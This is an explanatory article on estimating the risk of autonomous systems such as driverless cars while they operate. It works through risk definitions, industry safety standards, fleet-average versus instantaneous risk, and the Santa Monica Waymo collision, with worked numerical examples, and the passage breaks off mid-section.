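# Estimating the risk of an autonomous system while it operates

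## Why a system needs a risk estimate while it operates

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal without step-by-step human control. Examples include driverless cars, drones, underwater vehicles, warehouse robots and software agents. Before such a system goes into service, its developers usually state its risk as an average, such as injuries per million hours, over all the situations it is likely to meet. While operating, the system needs an estimate of the risk at its current location, because it has to choose a speed or decide whether to stop there.

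Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 km/h on a residential street in worsening rain, approaching a van at the kerb that is tall enough to hide a person. The car's brakes take half a second to engage, then slow it at 7 m/s² on dry tarmac but only 4 m/s² on wet. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the car stops in about 9 metres on a dry road. On a wet road it needs almost 13 metres, and it hits the person at about 17 km/h. At 20 km/h it would have stopped in under 7 metres even in the wet. The right speed therefore depends on how wet the road is, how likely it is that someone is behind the van, and how badly a collision at each speed would hurt them.

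Developers may know their fleet's average crash rate very well and still not know the risk at a particular moment. Waymo, the US robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Assuming an average speed of 20 mph, that is about 13 injury crashes per million hours, or roughly one chance in fifty million for any given five seconds. This average is useful for judging whether the fleet does less harm than human drivers would, but it doesn't help when the car is beside the van, because the same figure applies to five seconds on an empty avenue at night. Waymo partly accounts for such differences by adjusting its human benchmark for where in each city its cars drive, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

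Something close to the van case happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, a nine-year-old got out of the last of five cars queuing near an elementary school. She hurried out between her car and the SUV in front of it, into the path of an empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph, and suffered minor injuries in the collision. The road was dry and the speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The chance that a child will step out of a line of school traffic does not change at the sign where the limit does, which is one reason why fixed rules are a poor substitute for an estimate of the current danger.

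Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked to under 6 mph before it touched her. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car reacted very well once the child appeared, but it may still have been wrong to be doing 17 mph a few seconds earlier. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, according to the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened the investigation. Even a very good fleet average can't settle that question. The injury can't settle it either, because a child can be hurt even when the car's speed was sensible.

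### Risk and its parts

Safety engineers build the idea of risk out of a handful of simpler ones.

| Term | Meaning | Beside the van |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Injury or other damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | A pedestrian's broken leg |
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | A car moving too fast to stop within the distance it can see |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | Bruises at walking pace, possibly death at 50 km/h |
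| Probability | How likely the harm is, from 0 to 1, within a stated time or on a stated occasion | The chance of an injury during this one pass |
| Rate | The expected number of events per hour or per kilometre | Injuries per million hours |
| Exposure | How often, or for how much of the time, the system is in a given situation | The share of driving time that the car spends passing vehicles that could hide someone |

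Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, put these parts into a causal chain. A hazard stays latent until the surroundings make harm possible. For example, a car that brakes too weakly endangers no pedestrian on a road without pedestrians. When the weak braking and a pedestrian coincide, a hazardous event occurs, and if nobody can control that event, harm follows. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the source of the hazard occurs, how long the system spends in places where harm is possible, and how likely the hazardous event is to be brought under control, which engineers call controllability.

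Exposure is the part most easily lost in an average. One fleet might spend one hour in a hundred passing vehicles that could hide someone, causing 1,000 injuries per million hours while it does so and 3 per million hours the rest of the time. Its overall rate would be about 13, the same as that of a second fleet that causes 13 per million hours everywhere. The two averages don't show that the first fleet has a serious problem passing such vehicles and the second does not.

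ISO/IEC Guide 51, as quoted by Nolte and colleagues, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The risk-management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, the abstract of a DATE conference session organised by Peter Liggesmeyer, Rasmus Adler and Richard Hawkins, treats these two definitions as the roots of those in other standards. It links the first to how engineers set integrity levels, the grades of rigour they require for a safety function during development.

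That link is the main reason to prefer the first definition for comparing a long-run limit with a run-time estimate. Both can use the definition's two parts. Developers can set a limit on injuries of a given severity per hour, and a component in the car can estimate the chance of an injury of that severity in the next few seconds. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a design for automated driving, already applies the definition on the road. For each path the car might take, it predicts the probability and severity of every adverse event over a set time ahead, and looks for the first moment when the risk exceeds a threshold. The ISO 31000 definition is much wider and covers both a late arrival and a lucky run of green lights. That breadth may suit a company's board, but it gives very little guidance on what a braking system should compute.

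Under the narrower definition, a car that never moves poses almost no risk, even though it fails to provide transport. Nolte and colleagues would address this by extending "harm" to cover other things that people value, such as mobility and obedience to the law, and *The Safety Shell* counts leaving the lane and breaking a traffic rule among its adverse events. Combining probability with severity, as the definition requires, is also difficult. Multiplying them gives expected harm, but someone then has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death. Many engineers avoid that comparison by keeping a separate frequency limit for each class of injury.

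### The loop, and the monitor beside it

Most autonomous systems repeat the same cycle. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the report of a 2024 research seminar, calls it "sense-understand-decide-act". For a driverless car, the cycle can conveniently be split into sensing, prediction, planning and action. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) detect a van, the kerb and the wet road surface. Prediction software works out what everything in view might do next, and a cautious design also considers what might come out from behind the van. The planner compares several paths and speeds and chooses one. The controls then turn that choice into steering and braking, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later with new sensor data.

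A run-time monitor operates alongside this cycle. It reads some of the same data, watches the system or its surroundings, and raises an alarm or reports a score. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly complete version, in which the car's perception feeds both the ordinary driving function and a second channel that deals only with risk. This channel assesses what could go wrong, and how badly, if the car carries out its planned action. It also assesses the car's current abilities, including the health of its components and the effect of the weather on its sensors. In the van example, rain affects both assessments because it lengthens the stopping distance and makes a half-hidden person harder to see. A control step then adjusts settings that developers would otherwise have fixed in advance, such as the maximum speed or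 the minimum gap to other vehicles.

Schneider and colleagues want a system to estimate risk while it operates mainly to improve its performance. A car that can't assess current conditions has to assume the worst, so it drives on a dry, empty road as if it were passing a van in heavy rain. The paper describes a vision and some of its components but does not measure how much speed or safety a complete system would gain. It also keeps a simple final safeguard, because the part that estimates risk may itself depend on machine learning, which nobody yet knows how to assure as well as conventional software.

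*CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, notes that run-time monitors typically report whether the system has broken a constraint, without estimating the probability of failure. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) reports that designers of software that reconfigures itself during operation have largely left estimated risk out of its run-time decisions. A yes-or-no alarm is often good enough, as when a temperature sensor shuts down an overheating motor. But such an alarm cannot help a car choose between 20 and 30 km/h when both speeds are legal and neither breaks a constraint.

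The responses a monitor can trigger differ greatly in how long they take. Slowing down begins to work within a second. A restricted mode, in which the car stops overtaking or keeps to wider streets, for example, helps over minutes. Stopping takes seconds if the car stops where it is and longer if it has to find a safe spot, but a car that halts in its lane in heavy rain may well be hit from behind. Calling a human is slower still. After the Santa Monica collision, a remote agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. This was useful, but no remote agent could have helped in the second before the impact. For cars that hand control back to a driver on board, Schneider and colleagues report doubts about whether today's perception reaches far enough ahead to give the driver time to take over.

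For robots as well as cars, a risk estimate has to arrive early enough for the response it is meant to trigger. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, describes most failures as building up over many steps, through a missed precondition or a slow change in the surroundings. By the time the robot drops something, it may be too late to intervene usefully. The survey therefore treats monitoring as early detection of deviation.

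### What developers promise, and under which conditions

An autonomous system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which its developers designed it to operate. Heavier rain can put a car outside its ODD even if nothing in the car has broken.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 are based on this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

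The minimal risk condition is the stable state that a system tries to reach when it cannot safely continue. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposal for guidance on the UN rules, gives examples for a car, including stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or at the nearest parking spot.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by statistical testing, combines these pieces in the simplest way. The certificate puts an upper bound on how often the system fails under a stated range of conditions. If the weather goes beyond that range, the bound no longer applies, and a monitor starts a manoeuvre towards the minimal risk condition. This approach is sound but limited, because it treats the edge of the range as a line that the car has either crossed or not. Rain gets heavier gradually, and as *CUBICS* points out, a system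 may be unsure whether it is in "rain" at all. The danger also changes from one parked van to the next, even when the car is well inside its ODD.

### One risk or two?

Suppose the car has a good monitor, which reports a one-in-a-million chance of an injury in the next five seconds when the car is beside the van. Over an hour, that level of risk would amount to 720 injuries per million hours, more than fifty times the fleet average worked out above. The fleet could still stay far inside its long-run limit if the car met such a moment once a week, but not if it met one on every street. Even in the first case, meeting the limit may not be enough, because a fleet could do so and still take high risks outside every school. Participants in the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues report on thought that a purely statistical average would probably not do as a definition of "safe enough", partly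 because an average can improve while the risk moves from one group of people to another.

The comparison also assumes that the monitor and the developers use the same definition of "injury", and that an injury follows about one in every million of the monitor's reports of this figure. It leaves out anything that happens after the first five seconds, such as a van driver behind failing to notice that the car has stopped. What must be true for an estimate covering the next few seconds and a long-run limit to refer to the same risk?

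## Long-run expected harm, the measure used in development

Developers have to settle the long-run limit before the car drives anywhere, so that side of the comparison comes first. If a system spends a share w of its time in each kind of situation, and causes harm at a rate r while it is there, its long-run risk R is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

For the fleet that does badly beside parked vans, R is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 3, or about 13 injuries per million hours. Each r describes the danger in one kind of situation, which is close to what a run-time monitor tries to estimate. Each w is an exposure, and a car's sensors cannot measure beside one van how many more it will pass this year. Developers also need a limit to compare R with. Car makers have traditionally not stated any of these quantities as a rate.

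### Ratings in place of rates

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, engineers consider each malfunction in each situation where it could hurt someone. For each pair, they rate the severity of the injury from 0 to 3, the exposure to the situation from 0 to 4, and the controllability from 0 to 3, where 3 means that hardly anyone could prevent the harm. They then add the three ratings, as *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) explains. A total of 10 puts the hazard at level D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Totals of 9 and 8 give levels C and B, and 7 gives level A if no rating is zero. In all other cases, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough. The level determines how rigorously engineers must design and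 test the safeguard.

Each point stands for roughly a factor of ten, so adding the ratings corresponds to multiplying a frequency by probabilities, and the level is a rough logarithm of risk. But the scale has no stated reference point. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, point out that ISO 26262 gives no figure for acceptable risk or for how much each prescribed measure reduces risk. The ratings also depend on judgement, and de Gelder and colleagues cite an experiment that found them unreliable.

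IEC 61508, the general industrial standard on which ISO 26262 is based, treats risk more explicitly. Engineers state the acceptable risk, estimate the risk of the unprotected equipment, and specify safety functions that reduce the risk to the acceptable level. Suppose an unprotected press would injure someone every two years, and its owner will accept one injury in 10,000 years. The guard may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. This falls within level 3 of the standard's four integrity levels, which covers failure probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

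Car makers could leave the acceptable risk unstated because a driver was there to correct most failures. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a lane-keeping assistant. A driver could not control a violent steering movement, so a simple limiter, built to level D, has to prevent it. A gentle drift out of the lane is only a nuisance because the driver corrects it, so one such failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and ordinary road tests can confirm that rate. Without an attentive driver, the gentle drift can also end in a crash, and somebody has to decide how often to allow that.

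EU Regulation 2022/1426, which Salem and colleagues quote, requires the manufacturer of an automated driving system to define the acceptance criteria it will use to evaluate the remaining risk. But Nolte and colleagues, who reviewed the rules in force in early 2025, found that both this regulation and UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, treat risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses a similar benchmark. The German rules are less consistent, since one passage accepts the usual risk of local traffic and another requires greater safety than human drivers provide. The safety cases behind the UN's global rules of June 2026 also need some statement of what "safe enough" means.

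A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average one, because the accident statistics behind the average include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Turning "competent" into a number is difficult. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes one attempt, in which expert assessors record their opinion of a person's driving during a trip. Researchers have tried this only for keeping a proper distance on motorways.

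### A budget for each kind of harm

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing the ISO 26262 hazard analysis altogether for automated cars, partly because nobody can show that a list of situations is complete when the car must cope with almost anything that happens on a road. It also argues that a single exposure rating may force an unnecessarily cautious design, because snow and running pedestrians are common in some places and seasons and rare in others. It is also hard to say what counts as a hazard. If a fault limits braking to 4 m/s² on a dry road, a human driver who expects stronger braking may hit someone, but an automated car that measures its own braking can drive more slowly.

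Exposure is the most serious problem. For a conventional car, engineers can estimate it from statistics, because the brakes don't affect where the driver goes. But an automated car's own decisions determine which situations it meets. On the wet residential street, a car doing 30 km/h needs more than 4 m/s² of braking if someone steps out 10 metres ahead, while a car doing 20 km/h does not. Warg and colleagues make the same point about comfort, noting that a car instructed to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable will very rarely need much more than 4 m/s². Every w and every r in the equation for R therefore depends on how the car drives, so an analysis that takes exposure as given assumes the driving style it should help developers choose.

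Their alternative, the quantitative risk norm, starts from outcomes. Developers divide consequences into classes by severity, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and give each class a maximum frequency. They can add classes for events that hurt nobody, such as frightening a pedestrian or forcing another driver to brake hard. Next they sort all possible incidents into types, so that every incident belongs to exactly one. A type might be "collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h". Because one type can lead to several consequences, developers must estimate how its frequency divides among the classes. The norm holds if, for every consequence class v and all n incident types,

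f(v, 1) + f(v, 2) + … + f(v, n) < limit(v)

where f(v, k) is the frequency with which incidents of type k cause consequences of class v. Each incident type then yields one safety goal: keep this kind of incident below its allotted frequency.

The table applies the condition to invented figures, all per million hours. Warg and colleagues invented the split of slow collisions, 70% light and 30% more serious, for an example of their own. The other figures were invented for this table.

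| Incident type | Frequency | Light injury | Severe injury | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hits pedestrian or cyclist at 10 km/h or more | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| All other incidents with injury | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Total | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Limit | | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.04 |

This car meets its limits for light and severe injuries but exceeds the limit for deaths. Preventing more slow collisions would not help it meet that limit, because they kill nobody. The developers could cut the faster collisions from 0.4 to below 0.3 per million hours, perhaps by slowing the car wherever its view is poor. The norm lets them choose how to do this, which is its main advantage over a list of hazardous situations.

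The condition does not control who gets hurt. Warg and colleagues note that a norm could permit very few deaths and still be unacceptable if developers allotted all of them to collisions with children because children are harder to avoid. They also want the safety case to hold throughout the operational design domain, regardless of where, when and how people use the car. Read strictly, this is much more demanding than a fleet average, because a car driven only near schools would have to meet the same limits as one driven only on motorways. Warg and colleagues expect the car to meet its limits partly by assessing risk as it drives, but their paper deals with the requirement, not the assessment.

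### From the budget to a requirement on the car

Werling and colleagues show how a manufacturer can work downwards from such limits. Their framework supported the approval of a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Its acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance, meaning that the system must cause less harm than human drivers would. The framework applies this separately to three overlapping groups: all injuries, severe or fatal injuries, and deaths. For each,

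k × (system's rate) < (human drivers' rate)

where k is a safety factor greater than 1. In an illustrative data set, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of comparable driving. The human rate is then 0.15 per million hours for injuries that are severe or worse, and 0.01 for deaths. Restricting the system to easier roads does not automatically make the target easier to meet, because human drivers crash less there too.

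The next step is to divide the permitted rate among hazardous scenarios. Some scenarios last only a moment, and for these the framework calculates

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where each probability assumes that the preceding event has happened. In one example from Werling and colleagues, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens about once in 50 hours. If the automated car fails to react, it is certain to collide, and one such collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore kill someone every 500 hours. The developers allow this scenario one death in a billion hours, a tenth of the human rate for all scenarios together. The highest acceptable probability of failing to react is then

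10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in two million encounters. Under ISO 26262 the same hazard scores 2 for exposure and 3 each for controllability and severity, which makes it level B. That level tells engineers which development methods to use, but they could not recover the figure of one in two million from it.

Showing such a low failure probability directly would take about two million encounters without a failure. The framework therefore estimates it from the failure probabilities of the components. The car in the example has camera, radar and lidar systems, and brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. Suppose that in 1,000 trials of each, they miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Werling and colleagues add one to each count of misses and two to each number of trials, a standard correction for limited data, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002,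 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the obstacle is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That is 22 times the target, which could be met with about 2,450 trials of each sensor without a miss.

Werling and colleagues stress that the saving depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object, such as this obstacle, from its background. If that weakness made both sensors miss it at the same time once in 100,000 encounters, the failure rate would be 20 times the target, however well each sensor did alone. The framework models such shared causes explicitly, which makes the result more believable but requires data on rare failures.

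Conditions that last need a different calculation, because the system could fail at any point while they continue:

injuries per hour = share of time in the condition × hazardous behaviours per hour in it × P(collision) × P(injury)

For example, suppose the car spends 30% of its time following trucks, half of its failures to brake properly lead to a collision, and one collision in 100 is fatal (these numbers are invented). To stay within the same budget of one death in a billion hours, the car may fail to brake properly at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour of following a truck, or once in 1.5 million such hours.

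Developers don't need a safeguard against every scenario. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree will fall between the car and the one ahead about six times in a billion hours, and they accept the resulting risk of severe injury without further measures. They never accept risk this way for lasting conditions, because those take up too much of the driving time.

Both formulas include exposure, which no longer applies once the car is in the situation. While the car is behind a truck, its permitted risk of causing a death is 3.3 per billion hours, because the average of one per billion hours also counts the 70% of the time when no truck is there. The difference is much greater at the partly blocked lane, where the permitted chance of death is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter. In a few seconds, the car uses up the risk permitted for that scenario over 50 hours.

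The estimate of one encounter in 50 hours comes from vehicles already on the road, so the objection about exposure applies here too. The objection matters little for a system that only follows the car ahead through a traffic jam, because it makes few choices. But a robotaxi that picks its own streets, lanes and speeds could change the figure considerably.

### Estimating and measuring the long-run figure

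To estimate the total before deployment, developers need to repeat this kind of calculation for every situation the car is likely to meet. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the general method, which is to multiply the exposure to each scenario by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then integrate over all scenarios in the operational design domain. The exposures come from recorded driving. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, use 6,316 cut-ins by other vehicles, recorded over more than 110,000 km of European motorway driving, or about one every 17 km. They warn against testing only the cases that look dangerous, because a situation that one system handles easily may be critical for another.

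De Gelder and colleagues carried out a small version of the calculation for adaptive cruise control, with a simulated human driver as backup. In 63 hours of recorded driving, the vehicle ahead braked 1,300 times, or 20.6 times per hour. They simulated 10,000 variations of this scenario and picked out the 200 that came closest to a collision. Then they sampled new variations around those 200 and weighted the results to correct for deliberately choosing dangerous cases. The estimated probability of moderate or worse injury was 2.77 × 10⁻⁷ each time the vehicle ahead braked. This gave a risk of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one such injury in about 175,000 hours. Without the backup driver, the risk would have been 40 times as high.

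Cut-ins happened less than a quarter as often but carried three times the risk, because the driver could do almost nothing about them. The risks of all the scenarios add up to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is an upper bound for the scenarios studied because any overlap is counted twice. This result shows that the method works but is a weak basis for a safety claim. The statistical error for the braking scenario is nearly half the estimate, the vehicle and driver models are simple, and all the driving was recorded on one 50 km route in daylight and good weather.

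Two of their findings show how an average can differ from the present danger. Their tests showed that scenarios did not occur at a constant average rate, although analysts often assume this. Some hours contained far more braking or cutting in than chance would explain, probably because of differences in the road, the driver and the time of day. They also found that limited braking capacity made the braking scenario about 50 times as risky. If a car had weak brakes for 1% of its driving time, its long-run risk in that scenario would rise by only about half. A developer might well accept that increase, but a car should not rely on the long-run figure while its brakes are weak, because its risk in that scenario is then about 50 times the normal level.

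Once a fleet is in service, developers can count its crashes. Waymo's reported rate amounts to about 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. At its human benchmark rate, the same distance would produce just over 1,000, or about 5.6 times as many. Waymo's observed rate already reflects exposure, shared sensor weaknesses and anything else a model may get wrong.

### Should the average decide?

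Some people in the industry think a figure like Waymo's settles the question of whether automated cars belong on the road. Their argument for judging by net expected harm has four premises:

1. People will travel by car anyway, so the alternative to an automated car is a human driver.
2. An injury of a given severity is equally bad whoever suffers it and however it comes about.
3. Automated cars cause fewer injuries of each severity than human drivers would on the same trips.
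4. No other cost of using them is large enough to outweigh that difference.

If all four are true, replacing human drivers reduces harm, and delay leads to avoidable injuries. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted part of this reasoning in 2017, when it made a reduction in harm a condition for licensing. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that others go further. A well-known 2017 study argued for deploying automated cars once they are 10% better than human drivers, and some people would accept extra deaths now in exchange for faster progress.

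Koopman and Widen's first complaint is that nobody can know early on whether automated cars do less harm. When they wrote, the leading robotaxi companies had each driven perhaps one to three million miles without a human, while US traffic killed about one person for every 74 million miles. For injuries at Waymo, the complaint has lost most of its force. For deaths it has not, since human drivers at that national rate would have killed between three and four people over Waymo's entire mileage, and chance could easily halve or double so small a number. New companies start from zero, and old mileage may say little about new software. A faulty update can also make hundreds of cars fail in the same way on the same day, which a good record up to the day before would not predict. (How much driving it takes to confirm a rate is a statistical question that also affects run-time estimates.)

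The choice of human benchmark can matter as much as the mileage. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. New automated cars also have better crash protection and emergency braking than the average car, which could hide a computer driver that is worse than a person would be in the same vehicle. As a warning, Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of a driver-assistance feature, which estimated that early adopters crashed 11% more often with it on than off, even though their cars did much better than the US average. The choice of which crashes to count also matters. BMW's framework leaves out collisions that other people cause and the system cannot prevent. Koopman and Widen would count every crash, because a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind repeatedly without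 ever being legally at fault.

Their other objections would hold even if the measurements were perfect. They argue that it matters who is hurt. One researcher they quote imagines an automated car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 additional pedestrians. Many people would refuse to accept this despite 900 fewer deaths. The pedestrians would bear a risk created for someone else's benefit. In another of their examples, total deaths fall by half, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Warg and colleagues had already raised the same problem from an engineering perspective, warning against allotting a budget of deaths to children.

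Koopman and Widen also think it matters how the harm comes about. A fleet might cut pedestrian deaths by 90% and cause all the remaining ones by rolling through stop signs. Courts would not excuse a human driver for causing a death because the driver had prevented others. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Regulators also tend to look at particular dangers. US recalls usually concern a specific feature or behaviour, and Tesla had to recall cars that failed to stop fully at stop signs, regardless of their overall crash rate. The investigation into the Santa Monica collision similarly concerns how one car behaved near one school.

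A defender of net harm can answer some of these objections by having developers set separate limits for pedestrians, for children or for school streets, and require the car to do no worse than human drivers on each. That would deal with most cases of shifted risk. It fits negligence less well, because a court judges a single act in its circumstances, not the rate at which a fleet commits such acts. Protecting one group may also harm others. If a company delays a fleet that would save 900 lives in order to protect 100 pedestrians, the people who die in the meantime have a complaint too, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge that avoiding risk transfer may limit the technology's benefits.

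They keep the average as a requirement, calling a positive risk balance "necessary but insufficient", and that seems right. A fleet that obeyed every traffic rule and spread its harm evenly, but killed more people than human drivers, would be very hard to defend. It is less clear how far below the human rate a fleet must go. One survey they cite suggests that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's injury record reaches the lower figure but falls far short of the higher one.

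The extra conditions are harder to check than the average. If Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes were divided among children, cyclists, wet roads and school streets, many of the groups would contain only a handful. A fleet's average risk can therefore be well measured while there is still little direct evidence about the risk to a child outside a school in the rain.

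## Risk at this moment and over a stated horizon

Instantaneous risk, written h(t), is the rate of harm at time t given the state of the car and its surroundings at that moment, such as its speed, the wet road and the van at the kerb. It has the same unit as a fleet average, for example serious injuries per hour. A car passing the van outside a school may endanger a child for only three seconds, but engineers can still express the risk during those seconds as an hourly rate, just as a car can travel at 30 km/h without driving for an hour.

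### From a rate to a probability

To decide whether to brake, the car needs to know how likely harm is within some stated time, or horizon. In a very short interval Δt, the probability of harm is about h(t)Δt, so the probability of getting through unharmed is 1 − h(t)Δt. Multiplying these probabilities over all the short intervals up to a horizon s gives the chance of getting through the whole period, and subtracting that from 1 gives the short-horizon risk:

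P(harm within s) = 1 − exp(−∫h dt)

where the integral runs from now until s later. Eggert and Puphal (2023), in *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*, derive a warning score for drivers this way. In their version, h rises as the predicted distance between two vehicles shrinks. The car therefore has to predict how the scene will develop, because the rate two seconds from now depends on where everyone will be by then.

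When the risk is small, the formula gives almost the same answer as multiplying the rate by the time. The difference matters when a collision is close. A rate of 0.5 per second lasting four seconds multiplies out to 2, which cannot be a probability, while the formula gives 0.86. If the future is uncertain, the car should calculate the probability for each possible future and then average. Suppose the integral is equally likely to be 2, because someone is behind the van, or 0, because nobody is. The risk is then 0.43. Averaging the integrals first would give 0.63, which is much too high.

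The probability that two vehicles overlap at a given instant differs from h(t) because it has no unit of time. In *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, Weiss and Behl (2025) convert this probability into a rate for racing cars. They calculate the probability P that an opponent's car will overlap with their own at each of several moments, use P/(1 − P) as the rate, and apply the formula above. Suppose P is 0.1 throughout a two-second overtaking manoeuvre. The risk of collision is 20% if time is measured in seconds, but 0.4% if the same two seconds are measured in minutes. The conversion therefore implicitly assumes a time scale of one second. That scale seems to suit racing, since the method's average error over 446 simulated overtaking manoeuvres was 77% lower than that of five alternatives. There is no reason to expect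 it to suit a slow warehouse robot.

### The average of many moments

Over T hours of operation, the expected number of injuries is the integral of h over those hours. If the car spends a share w₁ of its time in a state where the rate is h₁, that state contributes w₁h₁T expected injuries. Adding up the states and dividing by T gives the equation for R that developers use, with the instantaneous risk in each kind of situation as its rate. Long-run risk is therefore an average of instantaneous risks. The weights must be shares of time, because shares of encounters would give a three-second pass beside a van as much weight as twenty minutes on a motorway.

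Take a car that spends 99% of its hours in ordinary conditions, at 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, and 1% in a bad state, at 10⁻⁵. Its long-run risk is

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.99 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

so it just meets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Yet the bad state accounts for half of all the risk, and while the car is in it, the rate is 50 times the limit. The margin is also very thin. The bad state takes up 36 seconds of an average hour, and another 0.4 seconds would put the fleet over its limit.

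Suppose a monitor looks ten seconds ahead. In the bad state, it reports a probability of 10⁻⁵ × 10/3,600, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ is per hour, which is equivalent to 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over ten seconds. The reported probability is again 50 times the limit. Comparing it directly with the hourly limit would make the car seem seven times safer than it needs to be. The excess doesn't prove that the car must stop, because a limit on the average permits some moments above it.

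Nuclear power stations have used both kinds of figure for years. OECD NEA (2019), the nuclear agency of the OECD countries, describes the risk monitor as one use of a "living" safety analysis, which specialists update as a plant changes. *Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the US electricity industry's research institute, explains how operators use a risk monitor. The instantaneous figure is the frequency of core damage (significant melting of nuclear fuel) given the current state of the plant's equipment. Multiplying the increase over the normal frequency by the time it lasts gives an added probability of core damage. A plant typically goes on yellow alert when its current frequency is twice the normal one, or when the added probability passes one in a million.

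These thresholds can give different results. If maintenance raises the frequency from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year (invented figures), the plant reaches yellow immediately on the first measure but only after about a week on the second. Weglian also points out that when present risk is judged by its ratio to the normal level, a safer plant reaches the threshold more easily. If improvements cut the two frequencies to 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, the plant is safer both normally and during maintenance, but the ratio rises from about 6 to 17, past the orange threshold of 10. The same would happen with a car if its present risk were compared with its fleet's average. An absolute limit in the same units as the risk avoids this problem.

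### An accident rate built from hazardous states

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) builds a long-run figure from separate states in this way. Its model has eight states, based on whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling above or below 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it is braking. Braking, defined as slowing by at least 2 m/s², stands for a hazard, such as a slower car ahead. The four braking states are therefore the hazardous ones, and accidents can happen only in them. An accident counts as serious if the car is travelling above 15 m/s and minor if it is below that speed.

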